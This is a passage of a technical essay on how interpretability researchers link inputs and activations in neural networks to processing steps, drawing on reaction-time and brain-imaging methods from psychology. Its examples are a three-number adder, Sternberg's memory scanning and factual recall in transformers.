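# Mapping inputs and activations to processing steps in neural networks

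## What has to be linked: inputs, activations and processing steps

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. Training adjusts the weights until the program does its task well, but nobody writes down the method by which the finished network gets from an input to an answer. Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover that method. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) describes the field's aim as reverse engineering the high-level algorithm that a network implements. An explanation of this kind divides the task into processing steps, which are operations that take some information and produce an intermediate result for later operations to use. Researchers then have to connect these steps to the inputs, which they can choose, and to the activations, the numbers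 that the network computes at each stage while it processes an input.

### Three numbers and more than one way to add them

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network that adds three whole numbers x, y and z, each from 0 to 9. The network might add x and y first and then add z, or it might add y and z first and then add x. Both procedures give the same answer on all thousand possible inputs, because (x+y)+z always equals x+(y+z). Even if the network gets every sum right, a researcher can't tell from its answers which procedure it follows.

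Pîslar and colleagues studied the same question in a real language model. They trained GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 124 million weights, to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without error. Their candidates also include adding x and z first and adding all three at once. Each candidate is a processing model, an explicit proposal of the steps that solve a task, their intermediate results and their order. They note that the number of candidates is unlimited, since anyone can add useless computation to an algorithm without changing its answers. Simple candidates come first because people can understand and test them, but the network may not use any of them.

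Psychologists faced this difficulty long before language models existed. *Cognitive computation using neural representations of time and space* (2020) cites work in mathematical psychology showing that behavioural data alone cannot uniquely identify even a very successful cognitive model. Storrs and Kriegeskorte (2019) similarly argue in *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience* that when a network does well at a task humans do well, this is not strong evidence that the two use similar computations.

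### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or symbols. In Pîslar and colleagues' experiment, the prompt has six tokens: the three numbers, two plus signs and an equals sign. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small has twelve layers and uses vectors of 768 numbers.

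The layers do not overwrite the vector at a position. They add to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream and describe it as the sum of the original token vector and the output of all the layers so far. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the update in one line:

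$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

Here $h_i^{l}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{l}$ is what the attention heads of that layer add, and $f_i^{l}$ is what its feed-forward block adds. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.)

Attention heads move information between positions. For a given position, a head calculates a weight for that position and each earlier one, uses the weights to mix information from those positions, and adds the result to the current vector. The feed-forward block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). The numbers between the two matrices are the neurons. After the last layer,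 another matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the probabilities of the next token.

According to *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), the residual stream is the only channel through which components pass information across layers and positions. If one layer computes x+y and a later layer uses it, the sum must be in the residual stream between them. GPT-2's heads read only the current and earlier positions, so the vector at y's position can contain x+y but nothing about z, and y+z cannot appear before z's position. This does not settle which order the model adds in, because at z's position the heads can fetch all three numbers.

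With six positions and 768 numbers at each, the residual stream of GPT-2 small contains 4,608 activations after every layer, or about 55,000 over the twelve layers. A program can record all of them exactly. Storrs and Kriegeskorte contrast this "perfect access" with brain research, because an experimenter can stop and restart a network, and disable and restore any combination of its parts. But the recorded numbers have no labels. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, together with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would not change the model's behaviour. Its individual numbers therefore need not mean anything on their own, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) likewise notes that activation vectors often have no interpretable dimensions as they stand. An intermediate sum may be represented along a direction, which is a weighted combination of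 many of the 768 numbers. Ferrando and colleagues explain that single neurons inside the feed-forward block are somewhat more likely to have separate meanings, because the nonlinear function acts on each of them individually.

### From inputs to steps, and from steps to activations

An explanation of the adding network needs two links. The link from inputs to steps shows which inputs change the result of a step. A researcher can work this out from the processing models, without examining the network.

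| Input (x, y, z) | x+y | y+z | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| (2, 1, 3) | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| (1, 3, 2) | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| (1, 2, 7) | 3 | 9 | 10 |

The first three inputs have the same answer, but they distinguish the candidates. Going from (1, 2, 3) to (2, 1, 3) changes y+z but not x+y, while going from (1, 2, 3) to (1, 3, 2) changes x+y but not y+z. Stimuli are inputs that an experimenter chooses in this way, to engage or vary a particular step.

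The link from steps to activations specifies where the network holds each result. The arithmetic alone doesn't determine this. The sum x+y might be in the vector at y's position after layer 5, in the one at the equals sign after layer 9, or nowhere. Geiger and colleagues treat each such assignment as a separate hypothesis. Even in GPT-2 small, there are 72 combinations of layer and position to consider, not counting the choice of which direction within the vector carries the sum.

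A linking hypothesis states which measured signal corresponds to which variable or step of a processing model. Vision scientists use the term for proposed relations between brain states and perception. *Linking hypotheses underlying Class A and Class B methods* traces one basic version to the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley: if perception is a function of the brain, then two different perceptions must correspond to two different brain states. According to the article, neuroscientists cannot test this directly because they cannot say with confidence when two brain states are identical. They could make that comparison in an artificial network. If the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (1, 3, 2) produce exactly the same vector at some location, that location does not hold x+y, since the sum is 3 for one input and 4 for the other. Different vectors would not show that the location does hold x+y, because they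 may differ only because y changed, or for a reason unrelated to addition.

Even complete recordings therefore do not determine what an activation represents. An activation that rises whenever x rises could represent x, x+y, or the full sum. Psychophysiologists, who infer mental states from bodily signals, have the same problem with heart rate. *Toward an Understanding of the Psychological Meaning of Physiological Synchrony* lists threat, joy, mental effort and temperature regulation among the things that can raise it, while anxiety can show up in the heart, the skin or the breathing. Well-chosen stimuli narrow the possible interpretations, but a processing model has to supply them first.

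The choice of link can also decide the result. Cognitive scientists who compare language models with people often assume that a word's surprisal (how improbable the word is under the model) corresponds to a person's response time. *The potential -- and the pitfalls -- of using pre-trained language models* (2025) reviews this and several similar assumptions. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) warns that a strong fit under one linking hypothesis may weaken or vanish under another. The same can happen inside a network. Someone who looks for x+y in single numbers of the residual stream may find nothing, even when x+y is easy to find by looking along directions.

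### Information that is readable and information that the network uses

Finding x+y at some location does not show that the network uses it. Geiger and colleagues prove this with a small network that adds x, y and z using three internal units. The first unit computes x+y, the second x+y+z, and the third z. The output layer multiplies these values by the weights 0, 1 and 0 and adds the results. On the input (1, 2, 3), the units hold 3, 6 and 3, and the answer, 6, comes entirely from the second unit. A probe, which is a small classifier or regression trained to predict a variable from activations, would recover x+y perfectly from the first unit, although that unit contributes nothing to the answer.

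If the output weights in their example are changed to 1, 0 and 1, the answer becomes the first unit plus the third, (x+y)+z, which is the procedure that adds x and y first. On every input, the three units hold the same values as before and the answer is the same. An observer therefore cannot distinguish the two networks even with complete recordings of the units and a complete list of answers. In a network this small, the observer could read the output weights, but that is rarely practical with 124 million weights and nonlinear functions in between.

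A researcher can tell the two adders apart by intervening on them. One way is ablation, which means removing a component's contribution, by setting its activation to zero or to an average over many inputs, to see what changes. If the first unit is set to zero on (1, 2, 3), the original adder still answers 6 but the altered one answers 3, which shows that the altered adder uses that unit. In this simple case, the size of the drop also reveals the missing value. A language model typically just performs worse after ablation, which indicates that the component matters but doesn't show what it held.

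*Parasite Features* (2026) defines a way of replacing activations that researchers call an interchange intervention. The researcher takes the value that a variable has under a second input, puts it into the run on the first input, and lets the computation continue. For example, the first unit of the adder holds 14 on (8, 6, 1). If the researcher puts that 14 into the altered adder's run on (1, 2, 3), the output should be 14+3, or 17, and any other output would count against the hypothesis. The advantage over ablation is that the inserted value has a definite meaning under the processing model, whereas a zero may correspond to no real input or, as in the adder, may mean specifically that x+y is 0.

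Trained networks also hold much information that can be read from their activations but isn't used. Geiger and colleagues examined BERT, a language model from Google, after training it to judge how the meanings of two sentences relate. One intermediate variable in their processing model was the relation between the sentences' object noun phrases, such as "odd idea" and "idea". Probes found this relation at nearly all the locations they tried. Interchange interventions showed that it affected the answer at only a few of them, and even there BERT matched the processing model on only some of the examples. A successful probe is therefore fairly weak evidence about how a network works, though it is useful for deciding where to intervene.

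In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) criticize many intervention studies for locating a component with a causal effect without specifying the operation it performs. They cite research on factual recall which found that the layers of a GPT model that carried a fact were not necessarily effective places to edit it.

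### Why the steps matter

One practical reason to identify the processing steps is to predict which inputs will cause errors. For example, two adders might both compute x+y+z, one starting with x+y and the other with y+z, with neither able to represent an intermediate sum above 20. Both are correct on all thousand inputs made of whole numbers from 0 to 9, because no two of those numbers add up to more than 18. But only the first adder fails on (15, 8, 1), where x+y is 23, and only the second fails on (1, 8, 15), where y+z is 23. Someone who knows the order of the steps can tell in advance which larger inputs to distrust, which testing on the original thousand inputs could not reveal.

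Another is finding the cause of an error. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied seven language models that had to close the right number of parentheses in a line of code. All the GPT-2 models scored 0% when the line needed four. The researchers found components that reliably promoted the correct token, but others outweighed them. In CodeLlama-7b, a model for writing code, a single attention head got almost 100% across all four versions of the task, while the whole model averaged 96%. Strengthening the more reliable components raised the accuracy of some models from 0% to around 100%, which is good evidence that interference caused the errors. The study does not explain how the reliable heads arrive at the right number, because it looked only at what components contribute directly to the final token scores.

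People also want to know whether a model reached its answer the way it appears to have. Pîslar and colleagues use the word faithfulness for the degree to which an explanation represents a model's true reasoning process. For example, a model asked which month comes four months after November may get "March" by moving around a cycle of twelve, or by adding 11 and 4 as ordinary numbers and converting the result. The correct answer doesn't show which method it used. *Arithmetic in the Wild* reports that Llama, Meta's family of language models, uses base-10 addition for cyclic concepts.

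## How psychology and brain imaging infer processing steps

A person's correct answer doesn't show how they reached it either, but experimenters can measure how long the person took. Pachella (1973), in *The Interpretation of Reaction Time in Information Processing Research*, argues that duration is the only property of a mental event that an experimenter can study directly while it happens in an intact person. Psychologists therefore based their first methods for finding processing steps on reaction time, the interval between the onset of a stimulus and the start of the response. Brain recordings later gave researchers other signals, many of which they interpret with the same reasoning.

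### Subtracting one task from another

The oldest method comes from *The speed of mental processes* (1868) by the Dutch physiologist F. C. Donders, who compared response times on three tasks. In the simple task, a person makes one fixed response to any stimulus. In the second, the person responds to one stimulus and ignores the others, which adds the step of telling the stimuli apart. In the third, the choice task, each stimulus has its own response, which adds the step of selecting one. If the average response times were 200, 240 and 290 milliseconds (ms), subtraction would give 40 ms for telling the stimuli apart and 50 ms for selecting the response.

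Pachella describes a study by Eriksen, Pollack and Montague that used the same logic to test whether people take longer to read longer words. People named one-syllable words faster than three-syllable words, but perhaps only because long words take longer to start saying. In a comparison task, people read the word in advance and said it when a light came on, so the measured time excluded reading. The difference between short and long words disappeared, and the researchers attributed all of the original difference to reading.

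Pachella raises two objections to this conclusion. First, the researchers had to know which steps naming a word involves before they could design the comparison task, and they had little evidence for their list. Second, they had to assume pure insertion, the assumption that adding or removing a step leaves the other steps unchanged. But starting to say a word when a light comes on may differ from starting to say it right after reading it, and the reaction times can't show whether it does.

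Egeth and his colleagues tested the assumption with two versions of letter-classification tasks. In one version people chose between responses, and in the other they either made or withheld a single response. With upright and upside-down letters, the two versions produced very similar patterns of results, and the single-response version was faster, as pure insertion requires. In another letter task the patterns differed sharply, so removing the choice of response had apparently changed the rest of the processing. Nobody can tell in advance whether this will happen. Sanders writes in *Reaction Processes* that nobody had seriously tested Donders's hypothesis before the late 1960s. Researchers who subtract one brain image from another rely on the same assumption.

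### Scanning a memorized list

In *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory*, Sternberg (1966) used a task that let him repeat the subtraction several times. On each trial, a person saw between one and six different digits, one at a time for 1.2 seconds each. After a two-second delay and a warning signal, a test digit appeared, and the person pulled one lever if it had been in the list and another if it had not. The person then tried to recall the list in order. Eight people each did 144 test trials and pulled the wrong lever on only 1.3% of them.

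The average reaction time rose by 37.9 ms for each digit in the list. A straight line accounted for 99.4% of the variance in the averages:

$$RT \approx 397 + 38s$$

where $s$ is the number of digits in the list and the time is in milliseconds. The line gives about 435 ms for one digit and 625 ms for six. Sternberg proposed that people compare the test digit with the memorized digits one after another, at about 38 ms per comparison. The 397 ms covers everything that doesn't depend on the length of the list, such as perceiving the test digit and moving the hand.

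Pachella points out that the straight line also provides a check on pure insertion. Going from two digits to three adds one comparison, and so does going from three to four. If an extra comparison altered the others, the successive increases in response time would probably differ. The check can only detect alterations that change how long a step takes.

Sternberg then repeated the experiment with sets of one, two or four digits that stayed the same throughout a block of trials. The six participants had already used a given set on an average of 120 trials, yet the slope was 38.3 ms per digit, almost the same as before. Corbin and Marquer's *Effect of a simple experimental control*, which examined the requirement to recall the list, cites a range of 35 to 45 ms per item from Sternberg's later review.

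Sternberg also found nearly equal slopes for "yes" and "no" answers, and concluded that people go through the whole list even after a match. If they stopped as soon as they found a match, they would need an average of $(s+1)/2$ comparisons when the digit was in the list and $s$ when it wasn't, so the slope for "yes" answers would be half the slope for "no" answers, about 19 ms instead of 38. (In the first experiment, the slopes were nearly equal for lists of two to six digits, but "yes" answers to one-digit lists were unusually fast.) He noted that searching the whole list could be faster than stopping at a match, even though it takes more comparisons, if checking for a match meant interrupting the scan after every comparison.

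People might instead make all the comparisons at once and respond when the slowest one finishes. The average time would still rise with the length of the list, because the slowest of six comparisons usually takes longer than the slowest of two. Sternberg calculated the largest rise that such a process could produce if the comparison times were independent, and the observed rise was larger. His calculation doesn't rule out comparisons that share a limited capacity. If four comparisons run together at a quarter of the normal speed, they all finish after 4 × 38, or 152 ms, the same time they would take in sequence. Reaction times that grow in a straight line are therefore good evidence that each item adds work, but weaker evidence that people handle the items one by one. Sternberg's page at the University of Pennsylvania lists a 2016 article defending high-speed scanning, fifty years after the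 original.

### Additive factors

Sternberg later found a way to look for separate steps without removing any of them, called the additive-factor method. The experimenter keeps the task the same and makes parts of it harder. According to the abstract of his paper *The discovery of processing stages* (1969), the method's main feature is the search for experimental factors whose effects on average reaction time do not interact.

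Suppose the test digit is either clear or blurred, and the memorized list is either short or long. The times below, in milliseconds, are invented.

| | Short list | Long list |
|---|---|---|
| Clear digit | 400 | 480 |
| Blurred digit | 450 | 530 or 600 |

Blurring adds 50 ms with the short list, and the longer list adds 80 ms with a clear digit. If blurring affects the stage that identifies the digit and list length affects a separate stage that compares it with the list, the delays should add when the experimenter combines them, for a total of 400 + 50 + 80 = 530 ms. If the time is 600 ms instead, blurring adds 120 ms with the long list but only 50 ms with the short one, which suggests that both factors affect the same stage. For example, a blurred digit may slow every comparison, so the delay grows with the number of comparisons.

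Sternberg (2001), in *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, gives the derivation. Let stage A last $T_A$ and stage B last $T_B$. If factor F changes only the duration of A, and factor G changes only the duration of B, then

$$RT(F,G) = T_A(F) + T_B(G).$$

The interaction is the difference between the effect of F at one level of G and its effect at the other:

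$$[RT(F_2,G_2)-RT(F_1,G_2)]-[RT(F_2,G_1)-RT(F_1,G_1)].$$

The $T_B$ terms cancel within each bracket, and the two remaining differences in $T_A$ cancel each other, so the result is zero. In the table, the additive result gives (530 − 480) − (450 − 400) = 0, and the other gives (600 − 480) − (450 − 400) = 70. The derivation holds for average times even when the durations of the two stages are correlated from trial to trial.

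Rubinstein, Meyer and Evans used the method to study how people switch between tasks. In four experiments, people sorted geometric objects or solved arithmetic problems, either alternating between two tasks or repeating one. Switching took extra time, more when the rules were complicated and less when a visual cue announced the next task. The effects of rule complexity and cueing were additive, which the researchers took as support for two stages, one that shifts to the new goal and one that activates the new rules.

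The method's two main assumptions are that the stages follow one another without overlap and that each factor influences only its own stage (selective influence). Pachella adds that a stage must deliver output of the same quality however long it takes. If blurring a digit degrades the first stage's output, it may also slow the comparisons, producing an interaction even though the stages are separate.

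Sternberg (2013), in *The meaning of additive reaction-time effects*, treats successive stages and selective influence as one joint hypothesis, so researchers don't need to prove selective influence beforehand. The hypothesis predicts additive effects on reaction time, and finding them supports it. An interaction shows that at least one part of the hypothesis is wrong, but not which part.

### When processes overlap

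Additive reaction times do not prove that one stage ends before the next begins. In a cascade model, a later process starts working on the partial output of an earlier one, and some versions still produce additive averages. *Overlapping stage models and reaction time additivity* (Miller, van der Ham and Sanders, 1995) examines which models with overlapping stages are compatible with additive times. Sternberg accepts that such models weaken the case for successive stages, but argues that all those developed so far produce additivity because they contain distinct processes that different factors influence selectively. On this view, additive times are still evidence for two separate processes, but weaker evidence about their timing.

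He defends this position against Stafford and Gurney, who claimed that a single process could also produce additive times. They studied the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a colour word, and varied how saturated the ink was and whether the word matched it. The effects on people's average times were additive. But in the simulation of a single process, the difference between mismatching and neutral words was 1.77, 1.10, 1.00, 1.12 and 1.47 (in arbitrary units) as saturation increased. Additivity requires these five numbers to be equal, so the simulation doesn't support the claim.

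Separate processes can also fail to produce additive times. *A Critical Path Generalization of the Additive Factor Method* (Schweickert, 1978) showed that when some processes run at the same time, factors that prolong different processes generally interact. Suppose two processes start together, each takes 400 ms, and the person responds when both have finished. Delaying the first by 50 ms gives 450 ms, and delaying the second by 80 ms gives 480 ms. Delaying both still gives 480 ms, because the first process finishes before the second. Additivity predicts 530 ms, so the factors interact even though the processes are separate and each factor affects only one of them. Schweickert used such interactions to work out part of the schedule, including which processes must come before others.

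The spread of reaction times can help distinguish models when the averages do not. If the durations of two successive stages are statistically independent, their variances add as well as their means. Sternberg reports that he and Seth Roberts used this stronger prediction on five data sets to distinguish stage models from a cascade model and another alternative that predicted the same averages.

### Following a model's variables in the brain

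Brain imaging let researchers ask where a processing step happens. *Cognitive computational neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2018) describes how researchers first assigned the boxes of psychological diagrams to brain regions and later assigned the arrows to connections between regions. The resulting maps show which regions are active during a task, but not what those regions compute. Kriegeskorte and Douglas add that decoding, in which a program predicts a stimulus or a decision from a pattern of brain activity, shows a product of the computation but not the process.

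Model-based imaging starts from an explicit processing model. Suppose a person repeatedly chooses an option that sometimes pays a reward, and learns how much to expect from it. A simple learning model keeps an expectation $V$ and updates it after each reward $r$:

$$\delta_t = r_t - V_t, \qquad V_{t+1} = V_t + \alpha\delta_t$$

The prediction error $\delta$ is the reward minus the expectation, and the learning rate $\alpha$ determines how far one error moves the expectation. The researcher chooses the learning rate that best explains the person's choices, then uses the model to calculate every variable for every trial. With a learning rate of 0.5 and an initial expectation of zero, four trials might go as follows.

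| Trial | Reward | Expectation | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.625 |

The reward is the same on trials 1, 2 and 4, but the prediction error differs. A brain signal that follows the reward should be equally strong on all three, while one that follows the prediction error should be strongest on trial 1 and weakest on trial 2. The researcher looks for regions whose activity rises and falls with the prediction error, allowing for the few seconds between neural activity and the change in blood oxygen that functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures.

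The error rises with the reward, so a region that responds only to reward will also correlate with the whole series of errors. The formula gives a stricter test, which is that the signal must increase with the reward when the expectation is fixed, and decrease as the expectation increases when the reward is fixed. A region that responds only to reward fails the second part. The result also depends on having the right learning rate. With a rate of 1, the same four rewards would give errors of 1, 0, −1 and 1, so a researcher who fits the rate poorly to behaviour will look for the wrong signal.

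### Finding the stages in the recordings themselves

Model-based imaging needs a model with the right variables, and a reaction time combines all the stages in one number. *The Discovery of Processing Stages* (Anderson, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) presents a method for measuring the number and durations of stages from an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of electrical activity at the scalp. The paper applies the method to associative recognition, in which people judge whether they have seen two items together before.

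Averaging the recordings across trials would blur the stages. If a person moves from the first stage to the second after 200 ms on one trial and after 300 ms on the next, the average at 250 ms mixes the two. A hidden Markov model avoids this by representing each trial as a sequence of unobserved states, each with a characteristic pattern of signals across the electrodes. A fitting procedure estimates these patterns and when each trial probably moved from one state to the next. In the basic model, the chance of leaving a state is the same at every moment, which makes very short stays the most common. A semi-Markov version can give the durations a more realistic distribution.

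Researchers need to check the number of states separately, because adding a state nearly always improves the fit to the recordings used to build the model, even if the new state only captures noise. One solution is to fit models with different numbers of states to most participants' recordings and keep the model that best predicts the recordings of the other participants.

The resulting states are unlabeled stretches of time with a stable pattern of activity. Two steps that produce the same pattern will merge into one state, and a single step whose activity changes halfway will split into two. To identify what a state does, a researcher can manipulate the task as Sternberg did. If a longer memorized list prolongs only the third state, and a blurred test digit prolongs only the first, the third is a reasonable candidate for the comparison of digits. This test is more direct than one based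 on additive reaction times, because each state has its own duration and the researcher doesn't have to infer the separate effects from their sum.

### Testing a link between a signal and a step

A researcher needs a linking hypothesis to interpret any of these signals. Sternberg compares assumptions in his own work to the linking hypotheses that Davida Teller wrote about in 1984. Such a hypothesis is testable if it rules out some results, and Sternberg's account of separate processes gives four conditions it must meet.

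Suppose signal $M_A$ is meant to measure step A and signal $M_B$ to measure step B. The researcher needs both a factor F that changes $M_A$ but not $M_B$ and a factor G that changes $M_B$ but not $M_A$. With F alone, $M_B$ may be a signal that nothing affects, and only its response to G rules that out. Similarly, G's lack of effect on $M_A$ means little unless G is strong enough to change something else.

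Roberts met these conditions in an experiment with rats. The rats learned that pressing a lever produced food once a fixed time, such as 20 seconds, had passed since a light came on. On some trials the light stayed on for minutes and no food came. The rats pressed faster and faster until about when food was normally due, and then slowed down. Roberts took two measures from the curve of pressing rate over time and found that some factors affected only the first measure and others only the second. Sternberg treats the result as evidence for an internal clock separate from the process that controls the pressing.

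A failed test is harder to interpret, because the link may be correct even though researchers varied the wrong factor. In signal-detection experiments, researchers try to separate how well an animal senses a stimulus from how it decides to respond. They had a measure of sensing that changes with the stimulus and not with the rewards, but for years they found no measure of the decision that stayed constant when the stimulus changed. Sternberg argues from work with pigeons that the decision measure was adequate and that the main factor used to influence the decision was wrong. With another factor, the two processes appeared approximately separate.

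A further difficulty arises when one step uses the result of another. When a person adds x, y and z by first computing x+y, a change in x changes the value at both steps, so the two values cannot meet the four conditions. Sternberg's solution is to measure a property of the later operation instead of the information it receives. That property might be the time a person takes to do the second addition, if it doesn't depend on how long the first one took. He cites work by the neuroscientist Jeffrey Schall and his colleagues as neural evidence that some stages do use information from earlier ones.

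### What these methods need from the measured system

Reaction-time methods only work on systems that take longer when a step is harder. GPT-2 small sends every token through the same layers, so an easy sum and a hard one take the same number of operations if the prompts are equally long. Researchers therefore can't infer the steps from its running time, unless the model writes out intermediate tokens and they count them.

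A researcher can use accuracy instead of reaction time, but has to know how the steps combine to determine it. With reaction time, the durations of successive steps add. Many other measures can be stretched or compressed, and Pachella warns that doing so can create an interaction or remove one. Suppose a network needs two steps to succeed, and their errors are uncorrelated. Making the stimulus harder in one way lowers the first step's success rate from 90% to 60%, and making it harder in another way lowers the second step's from 80% to 40%. Overall accuracy is 72% with both steps easy, 48% with only the first hard, 36% with only the second hard, and 24% with both hard. The first change lowers accuracy by 24 percentage points when the second step is easy and by 12 when it is hard, which looks like an interaction. But it reduces accuracy to two thirds of its previous value in both cases, and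 Sternberg shows that this constant proportion is expected from separate processes whose contributions multiply.

All these methods also require stimuli that change one step without changing another, and measurements precise enough to show that the second step stayed constant. Precise measurement is easy in a network because it produces identical activations whenever it processes the same prompt under the same conditions. But people vary from trial to trial even when the stimulus doesn't, and both the comparison of variances and the search for hidden states rely on that variation. In a network without added randomness, all variation has to come from the inputs the researcher chooses.

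## Writing down the candidate steps and choosing the inputs

A study of a network usually begins with an ability described in ordinary words, such as "this model knows facts". Such a description doesn't include steps or intermediate results that a researcher could compare with activations. Cognitive scientists often make these descriptions precise with a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr, who explained information-processing systems at several levels. A cash register illustrates the scheme (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024). The problem it solves is addition. Its algorithm depends on how it represents numbers. With decimal numerals, it adds the last digits first and carries to the next column when necessary. The implementation could be gears or a silicon chip.

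Marr's best-known scheme has three levels, but an earlier version, published with Tomaso Poggio in 1976, has four. Vilas and colleagues adapt the earlier version to neural networks. They put primitive operations, the building blocks that carry out the algorithm, between the algorithm and the implementation. They illustrate the levels with factual recall in language models.

### Defining the problem

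In their definition, a fact has three parts: a subject S, a relation R and an attribute A, as in (France, capital, Paris). A fact domain $\mathcal{D}$ is a fixed collection of facts, for example about political geography. Factual recall means completing a fact whose attribute is missing:

$$(S, R, \bot) \;\longrightarrow\; (S, R, A) \in \mathcal{D}$$

The symbol ⊥ marks the missing part. The definition specifies which answers are correct, but it doesn't cover finding the subject and the relation in the text. The network must do this first because a prompt is a sentence.

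Correct answers alone do not show that a network has the ability. Vilas and colleagues give the example of a network that separates pictures of cats and dogs from pictures of objects. It may have a general representation of animals, or it may rely on backgrounds that happened to appear with animals in its training pictures. They also recommend checking that the architecture could solve the problem as stated. GPT-2 small has 24 blocks in its twelve layers, so it cannot complete thirty sequential operations, each needing its own block, before it produces its next token.

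Analysing the problem can produce predictions before anyone proposes an algorithm. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) reason that because developers train these models to predict the next token, the models should do better when the correct answer is probable text, even on tasks where probability ought not to matter. They cite experiments by McCoy and colleagues with GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. When GPT-4 counted the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time if the answer was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in text. Any proposed algorithm for how GPT-4 counts has to account for these results, although they do not show which algorithm it uses.

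### An algorithm for recalling facts

Vilas and colleagues base their algorithm on *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024). The algorithm has three operations. AttributeBoost takes the subject, the relation or both, and raises the score of every attribute associated with them. AttributeCombine merges the resulting lists of scores. AttributeMax returns the attribute with the highest combined score. The table shows how this could work for the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", using invented scores and adding them to combine the lists.

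| Source of the scores | Italy | Rome | France | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject (Colosseum) | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Relation (country) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Subject and relation together | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The subject raises Italy and Rome equally, and the relation raises every country. Italy wins because it gets points from both.

For the primitive operation behind AttributeBoost, Vilas and colleagues propose a key-value memory. This is a set of paired vectors in which the key detects a pattern in the input and the value supplies the associated information. A feed-forward block has the right form for this. Leaving out constant terms, its output for a vector $h$ is

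$$f(h) = \sum_i \sigma(k_i \cdot h)\, v_i$$

where the keys $k_i$ come from the block's first matrix, the values $v_i$ come from its second, and $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function. When $h$ contains the pattern that key $i$ detects, $k_i \cdot h$ is large and the block adds a large amount of $v_i$. A key that responds to "Colosseum" could have a value that raises the scores of Italy and Rome.

Attention layers can also work as key-value memories, so the choice of primitive does not determine where the network performs the step. Locating the step requires a further hypothesis, such as Vilas and colleagues' example that middle-layer feed-forward blocks extract the subject's attributes at the subject's own tokens. If that hypothesis is correct, some keys in those blocks should respond strongly to subject tokens, and their values should raise the scores of that subject's attributes. An untrained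 network with the same architecture should not show this pattern.

In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) examined where 17 models recall facts. They added noise to the subject's vectors, which made the correct answer less probable, and then restored the original activations one place at a time. In GPT and Llama models, restoring early feed-forward blocks at the subject's last token raised that probability most. In Qwen models and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, restoring early attention layers had more effect. But in a second test, cutting out those attention layers made little difference. The researchers concluded that this test had not suppressed attention enough. A third test, in which they zeroed the output of five layers at a time, agreed with the first.

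The evidence about Qwen is therefore somewhat mixed. But even a clear result would refute only the claim about where the step happens, because the same algorithm could run in attention layers in one model and in feed-forward blocks in another.

### What a processing model must commit to

A verbal description of an algorithm can be too vague for a test to disprove. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) instead represents an algorithm as a causal model, a diagram without loops that leads from input variables through inner variables to the output. Each inner variable and the output have a rule for calculating them from earlier variables.

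In the Colosseum example, the inner variables are the three lists of scores. Their possible values are lists with one number per attribute, and the network must have all three before it can calculate the total. The model must also give the answer that follows when one variable changes and the others do not. Suppose the subject's list is replaced by the Eiffel Tower's, which gives 3 points each to France and Paris. France now has 5 points, Italy and Paris have 3, and Rome has none, so the network should answer "France". (An interchange intervention makes this change in a real network.)

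The researcher needs to write down at least one rival algorithm, because a correct prediction is weak evidence if every plausible algorithm makes it. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) proposes that the model looks up the answer instead of adding scores. First, early feed-forward blocks gather many attributes of the subject at its last token. The relation then moves to the last token of the prompt, which uses it to select the matching attribute. If the Eiffel Tower's attributes replace the Colosseum's, this algorithm also gives "France", so the replacement would not distinguish it from adding scores.

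The algorithms make different predictions about wrong answers. If the network adds scores, France should become more probable on the Colosseum prompt because it is a country. A strict look-up would not raise its probability, since France is not an attribute of the Colosseum. Two findings favour addition. Chughtai and colleagues found many wrong attributes that fit only the subject, and many that fit only the relation, among the model's most probable next tokens. In Pythia-2.8b, an open research model, some attention heads promoted "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the prompt asked for his country.

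The two methods also differ in order, because a look-up needs the relation before it can select the attribute, while a sum can take its terms in any order. Geva and colleagues stopped the last token from attending to earlier words, over a few layers at a time, in two GPT models. Blocking the words outside the subject, which express the relation, lowered the probability of the answer by 35–45% at the most sensitive layers. Blocking the subject lowered it by up to 60%, in later layers. A look-up requires this order, but the result doesn't rule out addition. Chughtai and colleagues also found heads that draw on both the subject and the relation, so a network may well combine the two methods.

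### Checking that the network does the task

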